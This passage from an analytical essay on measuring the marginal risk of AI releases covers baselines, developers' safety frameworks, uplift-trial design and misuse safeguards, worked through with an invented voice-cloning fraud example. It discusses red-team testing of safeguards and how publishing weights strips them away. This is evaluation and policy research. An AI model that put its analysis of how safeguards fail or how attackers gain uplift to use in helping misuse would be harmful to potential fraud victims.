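| 5 | 201 | 15% | 101% |

If five successive releases each raise the risk by 15%, every release passes but the total risk doubles ($1.15^5 \approx 2.01$). Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and it can happen even if every assessment is correct. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless developer lowers the baseline for everyone and the others relax their safeguards to keep up.

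*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to baselines that include the most dangerous models already available, so each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether they use this kind of baseline or one without modern AI.

Pilz and colleagues note that a model's measured performance improves continuously, whereas a new ability can appear abruptly. An evaluator who tracks only a test score might see five similarly small gains and miss that one of them made a new kind of attack possible.

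One remedy is to freeze the baseline at a past date. If added risk is measured from the start, the second release already breaks the 25% limit. But after the fifth release, a sixth that added no risk would also fail, so the rule would no longer separate harmless releases from harmful ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, says fixed standards are clear and consistent but could handicap a developer whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

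A cumulative budget avoids the problem with the sixth release. If all releases together may raise attacks by 25% and the first raises them by 15%, later releases may raise them by about 8.7% from the new level. A release that adds nothing uses none of the budget. But someone has to administer the budget across competing companies, and allocating it in order of release rewards companies for rushing.

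Developers could also report absolute risk next to marginal risk, for example by stating that a model adds 15% and brings the total to 201 attacks a year. Reporting doesn't prevent attacks by itself, but it shows how the increases accumulate. Absolute risk is hardest to report for catastrophes, which Williams and colleagues point out are too rare to provide much data. It is probably most sensible to use a frozen baseline to track the total and a current one to decide on each release, because neither baseline is suited to both purposes.

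### Whether a developer must answer for its rivals

If rivals made the first four releases, the fifth developer can object that it shouldn't have to answer for a total it did not create. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a version of this argument. Anthropic had earlier committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

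This is a strong argument against making each developer responsible for the whole total, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to report the total or having a government limit it.

*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, questions whether one developer's contribution to the total risk is so small. There are only three to ten leading developers, so the post argues that each one's share should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. It also argues that treating marginal risk as normal undermines cooperation, when developers should agree not to build dangerous systems at all.

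A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* responds with an example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause the harm. The chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99.2%. Without one of them, the chance is 96%, so each developer's marginal contribution is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total. The commenter is right that a marginal share can be tiny even with three developers, but this one is tiny only because the other two already make the harm 96% likely. The three marginal contributions add up to just 9.6 points, which leaves almost 90 points of risk that no developer has to account for.

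### When two releases combine

Uplift is hard to divide between two releases when one lowers the data requirement and the other lowers the skill requirement. Suppose 10,000 people would like to fake someone they know. Of these, 400 have enough photographs, 500 have the skill, and 20 have both. Release A reduces the data requirement to one photograph, which everyone has, and release B removes the need for skill.

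| | Added if released first | Added if released second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release A (one photograph) | 480 | 9,600 | 5,040 |
| Release B (no skill) | 380 | 9,500 | 4,940 |

Neither release alone adds many attackers, but together they add 9,980. A marginal assessment attributes almost all of these to whichever release comes second. It therefore favours the developer who releases first, even though the two contributions are nearly equal.

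The average over both orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives a fairer division and would be a reasonable way to share the cost of helping victims. But it is the wrong number for deciding whether to release B once A is out, because releasing B would then add 9,500 attackers.

A better assessment of A could have warned of this. After release A, the number of people who lack only skill rises from 380 to 9,500. An evaluator could report that figure alongside the 480 new attackers without predicting who will release B or when. Developers and governments would then know how much depended on the skill requirement staying in place.

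### What the developers' frameworks provide

The main developers have published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. The table draws on Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For the other four developers, it uses wording that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025 and skill levels from the Frontier Model Forum's list of thresholds for cyberattacks.

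| Developer | Baseline | Least skilled attacker named | Rivals' releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for novel chemical and biological weapons | Someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Can help justify going ahead, with extra approval |
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for known chemical and biological threats | Someone with a basic relevant technical background | Can justify weaker safeguards, on conditions |
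| Google DeepMind | Other public models, when it sets security levels | None | Can justify weaker security |
| Meta | A world without this particular model | None | An equally capable rival could mean that Meta's model isn't essential |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open models | Low-skilled attackers | Open models count in the baseline |
| Amazon | Public research and tools, such as internet search | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | May count as existing tools |

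OpenAI's wording accounts for falling input requirements best. OpenAI tracks a capability only if existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". If a novice can now carry out an old attack that only experts could before, that counts as new.

Two equally dangerous models could both pass Meta's test if different companies released them. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model, and in this case the scenario could occur with either one.

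OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for its biological and chemical threshold, but the safeguards it requires can change in response to what rivals release. It may weaken those safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also find that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Its safeguards could still fall to just above the other developer's level.

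Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If marginal reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must approve the risk report, which normally needs only two executives' approval. Anthropic has also promised to delay highly capable models when it is clearly in the lead and cannot yet make a strong case that they are safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favors honesty about such limits over commitments that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but warns that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

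The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that every biological threshold it reviewed calls for "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. None of these terms sets a numerical limit such as 25%, so developers have to judge how much uplift is too much. For cyberattacks, the Forum also leaves open whether modest help to a whole population of novices should count the same as a large gain for one attacker. Lower input requirements tend to produce modest help to many people.

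The one-photograph editor would probably fall outside these frameworks. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks. Sexual fakes of private people can be very common without meeting either standard.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers comparisons with other models. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let a developer assess security risks, such as theft of a model, relative to open models. It is less clear whether a developer may use the same reasoning for safety risks, which include misuse by customers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the code and Californian law. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

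That foundation may change soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising it after its model Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that threshold.

### Why an assessment at release goes out of date

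Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of an attack fell at the same rate, an attack that cost $1,000 in computing at release would cost $77 a year later and about $6 after two years. Someone with $50 to spend could afford it after 14 months. By then, an evaluator who had concluded that only well-funded attackers could use the capability would be wrong.

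A real attack might not get cheaper so quickly. The estimate is for benchmark scores, and computing is only one of an attacker's costs.

Much of the fall in input requirements comes from newer models. As rival models catch up, more people can carry out the attack, but less of the risk is due to the original release. The marginal uplift of that release can drop to zero even while the danger it once added remains and grows.

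Rules tied to the leading models have the same weakness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below them. As closed models improve, a capability that once called for the most intensive checks can qualify for the lightest ones while remaining just as harmful. The framework also acknowledges that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm a model will eventually cause.

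Judgements of uplift can also become outdated. Kapoor and colleagues gave automated flaw-finding a low rating in early 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it with open models. The AI-built attacks on PHP in 2026 don't prove the rating wrong, because defenders developed them with restricted models, but nobody could safely rely on the rating now.

Regular reassessment helps if it is frequent enough. Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of a given score falls by about 47% in three months and 72% in six.

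## How an evaluator can measure the change

Suppose a company is about to release a voice system that can clone a person from three seconds of speech, when the best existing tool needs 30. (The system and all the figures about it are invented.) An evaluator wants to know how many more people could use a cloned voice to deceive somebody's relatives, how many more people they could imitate, and how much harm would follow. The work could go in this order:

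1. State the harmful result and the threshold for reaching it.
2. List everything an attacker needs.
3. Measure a requirement curve for each input that the system changes.
4. Test people of several skill levels with the new system and with the best existing tool.
5. Estimate how many people have each input.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for attackers, attempts and harm.
7. Set a date or an event for repeating the work.

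### The threshold and the list of requirements

A similarity score is easy to compute, but fraud depends on whether a listener believes the caller. A better threshold is that at least half of relatives, phoned without warning, still believe after a minute that they are talking to their family member. One half is arbitrary, so the evaluator should set it before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to pick a level that the system just misses. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to tests of whether AI helps non-experts plan attacks with CBRN weapons. The evaluator decides in advance who counts as a non-expert, which outcomes count, and what participants without the model may use.

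The relatives must consent to the study without knowing which call is the test, so they could agree months ahead to receive a few test calls. An evaluator could also add such experiments to exercises that an organisation already runs, such as phishing training, as *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests. The paper also describes a study that sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. A test call can't ethically feature a sobbing daughter, and a calm listener has more time to doubt the voice, so the test would probably understate how well a clone works in a real fraud.

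For this fraud, the attacker needs speech from the person to be imitated, the skill and time to use the tool, a subscription or a computer, some knowledge of the family, and a way to receive the money. The new system changes only how much speech, and perhaps how much skill, the attacker needs. The evaluator should still list the other requirements, because any of them may be what limits the attacker.

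### Measuring two inputs together

More working time may make up for less speech, and vice versa, so the evaluator varies both. The table shows the share of relatives who still believe the caller after a minute.

| Speech available | Existing tool, 1 hour of work | Existing tool, 20 hours | New system, 1 hour | New system, 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 10% | 25% | 50% | 54% |
| 10 seconds | 26% | 50% | 58% | 61% |
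| 30 seconds | 50% | 58% | 62% | 64% |

For someone who spends an hour, the speech required falls from 30 seconds to three. Someone who spends 20 hours could already manage with ten seconds, so their requirement falls much less. The bottom row also shows a performance effect, because people who already had 30 seconds of speech now persuade 62% of relatives instead of 50% with an hour's work.

Estimating one of these percentages to within ten points takes about 96 calls ($1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.1^2$), or about 1,150 for the whole table. Testing only the combinations near the threshold would take fewer calls. Some of the calls should come from the real family member, because people doubt genuine voices too.

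### Choosing the people and the comparison

The curves show what the tools can do when competent people use them. To find out who can use them, the evaluator has to recruit people at several skill levels, with a minimum and maximum for each. For most of their tests, Gupta and colleagues accepted people who had completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the subject. That range would be too narrow here, because an easier tool may bring in people with no relevant skill. Complete novices, regular users of AI and people who work with audio would make three reasonable groups.

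None of the participants will be actual fraudsters. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind, and the interviewees named recruitment as one of the main difficulties. Researchers have to use students or professionals instead, and their motives differ from an attacker's. One interviewee said that a person who has never used AI may gain little from it today but a lot after six months of practice.

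*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, people with AI, and AI working alone. The third is useful for studying skill requirements, because if the AI does as well alone as it does with a novice, the novice's skill no longer matters. In the voice trial, the people without the new system should have the best existing tool, not just a search engine.

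Gupta and colleagues' design roughly separates the access effect from the performance effect. One group uses the model from the start, and comparing it with people who have only internet search shows how much the model helps someone starting from nothing. Another group works without the model on the first day and uses it to improve the same work on the second. Because the people who never get the model don't return for the second day, the improvement measured in this group includes whatever anyone would have gained from another day's work. Adding a group that revises its work without the model would fix that.

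Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described some problems that can spoil even a well-designed trial. A company may update its model partway through, or people in the comparison group may use AI secretly. Researchers can ask for a fixed version of the model, hand out restricted laptops, and offer an amnesty at the end to anyone who admits to cheating. But participants will still know which tool they are using, so some of the difference between the groups may come from what people expect of AI.

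### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 1% of novices can reach the threshold with the existing tool and 3% can with the new system. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group, or arm, is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The value of $z_\alpha$ depends on how often the evaluator will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of $z_\beta$ depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80%. So

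$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.0099 + 0.0291)}{0.02^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.039}{0.0004} \approx 764$$

The trial needs about 1,530 people in all. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. By the same formula, a trial of 110 people could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the new rate was about 15% or higher. Yet among a million would-be attackers, a rise of two percentage points would mean 20,000 more people.

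Stricter standards require even larger trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the false-alarm rate at 0.5% for new causal claims. Vaccaro and colleagues keep it at 5% but want at least 95% power, because they think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Power | People in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 764 |
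| 0.5% | 80% | about 1,300 |
| 5% | 95% | about 1,270 |
| 0.5% | 95% | about 1,930 |

For a decision about releasing a system that is hard to withdraw, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, but their suggestion for the smallest effect worth detecting is less convincing. They measure uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of a concerning level. A trial designed to detect a fivefold increase could easily miss the voice system's threefold increase. A ratio also doesn't show how many people it applies to.

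*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical power, since regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Watching 20 novices closely might well reveal which requirement stops them, at a fraction of the cost of a large study. But it couldn't distinguish a 1% success rate from a 3% one, because at either rate the most likely outcome is that none of the 20 succeeds. It makes sense to do the small study first and use it to design the large one.

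### What a non-significant result means

A result that isn't statistically significant is compatible with no difference, but it may also be compatible with a large one. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the top of that interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17% with AI. Among a million similar people, that would mean more than 100,000 extra successes, while the bottom of the interval would mean about 50,000 fewer. The trial is reasonable evidence against the claim that AI tripled the success rate, under its conditions and with the models of mid-2025, but it is not evidence that AI made no difference.

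To claim that uplift is small, an evaluator should use an equivalence test, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The evaluator states in advance how large an increase would matter, and the trial supports a claim of safety only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the new voice system makes no difference and 1% of novices succeed either way, ruling out an increase of two percentage points with 80% power would take about 300 people in each arm. Ruling out an increase of half a point would take about 4,900 in each arm, or nearly 10,000 in total, about twice the size of the largest study in Paskov and colleagues' sample. Among a million people, an increase of half a point would still mean 5,000 more who succeed, so for a crime that many people might try, no practical trial can show that the effect on the whole population is small.

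A null result also applies only to the method of attack that participants tried. One interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on others.

### Why a trial misses the wider pool

If the researchers give every participant 30 seconds of the target's speech, the trial can't detect any benefit from needing only three. Each participant should instead get a target drawn at random, with only the speech that is available for that person. (The targets would be volunteers.)

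Even then, the effect would be too small for a trial of practical size to detect. Suppose 60% of people have at least 30 seconds of speech online and 70% have at least three. If nothing else changed, the share of novices who succeed would rise from 1% to about 1.17%. Detecting that rise would take about 60,000 people in each arm. Estimating how many more people are exposed is far easier. A random sample of 1,000 people would show that about 10% have between three and 30 seconds of speech online, give or take two points. In a country of 50 million adults, the new system would therefore expose about five million more people.

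The count also helps explain the trial's result. A threefold rise in success is the product of a 1.17-fold rise from the extra targets and a 2.57-fold rise from everything else, such as an easier interface or better clones. On a logarithmic scale, the drop from 30 seconds to three accounts for only about a seventh of the increase, although any announcement would probably lead with it.

The five million would matter mainly to attackers with a particular person in mind, since a fraudster who will imitate anyone already had 30 million people to choose from. Attackers who know their target may also have private recordings, such as old voicemails, so the evaluator should both search the web and ask people what recordings their acquaintances have of them. The survey should also cover skill and equipment, in case these correlate with having recordings.

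The hardest number to estimate is how many people would try. Few people will admit in a survey that they would, and crime records leave out those who have so far lacked the means. An estimate for the voice system might fall anywhere between 10,000 and one million novices.

### Combining the estimates

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks experts how AI changes each factor and expresses each estimate as a range of values with probabilities attached. A computer then picks one value for each factor at random, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The results form a range for the total. Applied to novices and the voice system, the inputs might be:

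| | Central estimate | 90% range | Uncertain by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who would try | 100,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | 10 |
| Increase in the share who can do it | 2 points | 1 to 4 points | 2 |
| Calls each makes in a year | 3 | 1 to 9 | 3 |
| Calls that end in a payment | 2% | 0.5% to 8% | 4 |
| Loss from each payment | $3,000 | $1,000 to $9,000 | 3 |

The central estimate is 2,000 more attackers, 6,000 more calls and $360,000 more in losses a year. If the factors are independent and each has a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, there is a shortcut to the range. With $k_i$ as the numbers in the last column, the total is uncertain by a factor of

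$$K = \exp\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\ln k_i)^2}$$

which here is about 24. The 90% range for losses is therefore about $15,000 to $8.7 million. Multiplying all the lowest values and then all the highest would give $500 to $259 million, which is much too wide, because all five estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once.

The formula also shows where more research would help. A perfect trial that removed all uncertainty about the two-point increase would reduce the overall factor only from 24 to 22. Knowing the number of willing novices to within a factor of three would reduce it to about 12. Researchers who have already run one decent trial should probably put further funding into studying who would commit the crime.

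### When to repeat the work

Four new leading models came out during the biology trial, which cost $1.9 million. In reflections published by METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the trial proposes repeating such trials about every six months, perhaps more often later, with cheaper benchmark tests for each model in between. Adding another model to a trial costs relatively little because most of the cost is fixed.

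Six months can still be too long. RAND's trial of hacking with chatbots ended in January 2026, and Sperisen and colleagues found that agents available that April could solve all of its challenges. A fixed date therefore works best as the latest date for a review, with some events triggering an earlier one. For the voice system, these might include a rival tool that needs no skill, the publication of a comparable model's weights, or a service that removes one of the other requirements on the list.

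Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift between trials from a new model's benchmark scores, using the relationship between scores and uplift in earlier trials. But there are few trials from which to estimate that relationship, and the forecast would not reflect a fall in the required clip length from 30 seconds to three unless one of the benchmarks varied clip length.

The METR proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. A company can't do that once it has published the model's weights, so the evaluator has to do the full assessment before release and put more emphasis on the top of the range.

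### What other evidence can add

A benchmark score measures what a model can do, but several other conditions must hold before that ability causes harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue this about hacking in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They wrote 100 questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot and tested three leading models of 2024 on them. The models answered at least 90% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 33% to 55%. Despite these results, they judged the risk only moderate, because the help sped up known techniques but didn't let complete novices carry out whole attacks.

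An evaluator can ask whether a capability cuts attackers' costs, lets them reach many more victims, needs little expertise and gets past defences. Other questions are who would use it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it widens the pool of attackers. In the case of phishing, language models write good emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. An industry group did see a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. For many phishers, what they lacked may have been an address to send victims to, in which case better writing wouldn't have helped. Slow adoption could also explain why phishing didn't rise.

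Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the main objection, that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. This objection is stronger now, because their moderate rating applied to chatbots that answered single questions, and by spring 2026 agents were completing whole attack challenges. Benchmarks are useful for deciding when to run a trial, but they can't replace one. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, yet access to models of that generation produced no significant gain in Hong and colleagues' laboratory.

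Expert estimates can cover factors that tests don't measure, but they have a poor record. Forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in the biology trial. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the forecasters overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them. Experts have also sometimes underestimated the progress of AI itself. Goldstein and Sastry cite forecasts for a mathematics benchmark that were well below what models then achieved. Researchers can check these forecasts against results, but they usually can't check an estimate of how many people would attempt a crime, which is the largest uncertainty in the voice example.

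Incident reports and records of banned accounts are the only direct evidence of what attackers do. Goldstein and Sastry warn that undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones, in which case collecting more reports won't remove the bias. Careful attackers are probably underrepresented, and a company's account records contain nothing about people who run an open model at home.

| Evidence | Typical bias |
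|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Overstate present harm, because they leave out the attacker's other requirements; understate it if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability |
| Trials | Understate what determined or practised attackers can do; miss changes in the number of attackers and targets |
| Expert estimates | Overstated novices' success in the biology trial; have understated the pace of AI progress |
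| Incident reports | Undercount, and overrepresent careless attackers and victims willing to come forward |
| Account records | Miss users of other companies' models and of open ones; can rise just because detection improves |

Goldstein and Sastry's PPOu framework (plausibility, performance and observed use) puts these kinds of evidence in order. An evaluator first asks whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, then how well it does so compared with the alternatives, and finally whether people use it that way. Each stage reduces a different uncertainty, and Goldstein and Sastry advise policymakers not to rely on any one stage alone.

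Evaluators can easily miss a falling input requirement at two of these stages. Cloning a voice was already plausible before the new system, so the plausibility stage shows no change. Observed use reveals a change only after it has harmed people. The performance stage, which Goldstein and Sastry rightly define to include cost and ease of use as well as quality, will show the change only if the tests vary the amount of input.

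Observed use still helps correct wrong guesses about who the attackers will be. In the 1980s, US analysts worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities.

### Safeguards as a requirement added back

If the company runs the voice system on its own servers, it can refuse suspicious requests. The evaluator can treat that protection as one more requirement and measure it by how much time it adds for an attacker.

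Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to turn this time into an annual risk estimate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some level. The developer pays skilled testers to try to get harmful help from the protected system and records how long it takes them. If an attacker without safeguards in the way would reach some chance of success after $t$ hours, and the safeguards add $e(t)$ hours, then

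$$p_{\text{post}}(t + e(t)) = p_{\text{pre}}(t)$$

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after adding safeguards. Attackers differ in how long they will persist. If $f(t)$ describes the spread of those times, $a$ is the number of attempts a year and $D$ is the average damage from a success, the annual risk in any situation $A$ is

$$R(A) = a\,D\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The uplift is the risk with the protected system minus the risk with no new system. Suppose the voice system's safeguards add eight hours, and anyone who can't spare that time uses the existing tool instead.

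| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without the new system | With it, no safeguards | With it and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10 hours | 30% | 1% | 3.5% | 2% |
| 40 hours | 20% | 2.5% | 4.75% | 4.5% |
| Average | | 1% | 3% | 1.7% |

Success here means being able to make a convincing call. By the earlier central estimates, each person who succeeds causes an average of $180 in losses a year (three calls, each with a 2% chance of a $3,000 payment). With 100,000 attempts a year, the new system adds $360,000 in losses without safeguards and $126,000 with them. The safeguards work well against people who give up quickly but hardly affect the most persistent.

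Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is particularly unsuitable here, because it leaves out anyone who attempts the attack only because it has become easier. If the new system raised attempts from 100,000 to 150,000, the added losses with safeguards would be $279,000, more than twice the original estimate. An evaluator can correct this by using a different number of attempts, $a$, for each situation.

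The model also suits slow attacks better than quick ones. Clymer and colleagues consider large-scale harms that take a novice at least two weeks of work. In their simulation, risk takes three months to cross the limit after safeguards suddenly fail, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. Voice fraud might take only an afternoon and a single successful request. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make for such harms.

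It fails altogether if the company publishes the model's weights. People can then run copies without the company's safeguards, so $e(t)$ falls towards zero. The relevant estimate is then $360,000, the figure without safeguards, which can keep growing as more people learn to use the model.

### A specimen result

The evaluator's findings should fit on a page. For the voice system, it might read:

| | Finding |
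|---|---|
| Harmful result | A relative, phoned without warning, still believes after one minute that a cloned voice is a family member |
| Threshold | At least half of relatives believe it |
| Baseline | The best existing voice tool, on the date of the test |
| Requirements before | 30 seconds of speech with one hour of work, or 10 seconds with 20 hours |
| Requirements after | 3 seconds of speech with one hour of work |
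| Requirements unchanged | Knowledge of the family; a way to receive money |
| Requirement curves | With one hour of work, belief rises from 10% to 50% at 3 seconds of speech and from 50% to 62% at 30 seconds |
| Groups newly able | Novices: success rises from 1% to 3%, or about 2,000 more attackers (90% range 180 to 22,000) |
| Groups that improve | People who could already clone a voice from 30 seconds of speech |
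| Targets newly exposed | About 5 million of 50 million adults, counting only speech online |
| Added calls by novices | About 6,000 a year (430 to 84,000) |
| Added losses from novices | About $360,000 a year without safeguards ($15,000 to $8.7 million) |
| Effect of safeguards | Add about 8 hours for an attacker and cut the central estimate to $126,000, if the number of attempts stays the same; no lasting effect if the weights are public |
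| Main uncertainty | How many novices would try: anywhere from 10,000 to 1 million |
| Not measured | Distressed listeners; private recordings; added harm from experienced attackers; changes in defences |
| Repeat | In six months, or sooner if a rival tool removes the need for skill or someone publishes a comparable model's weights |
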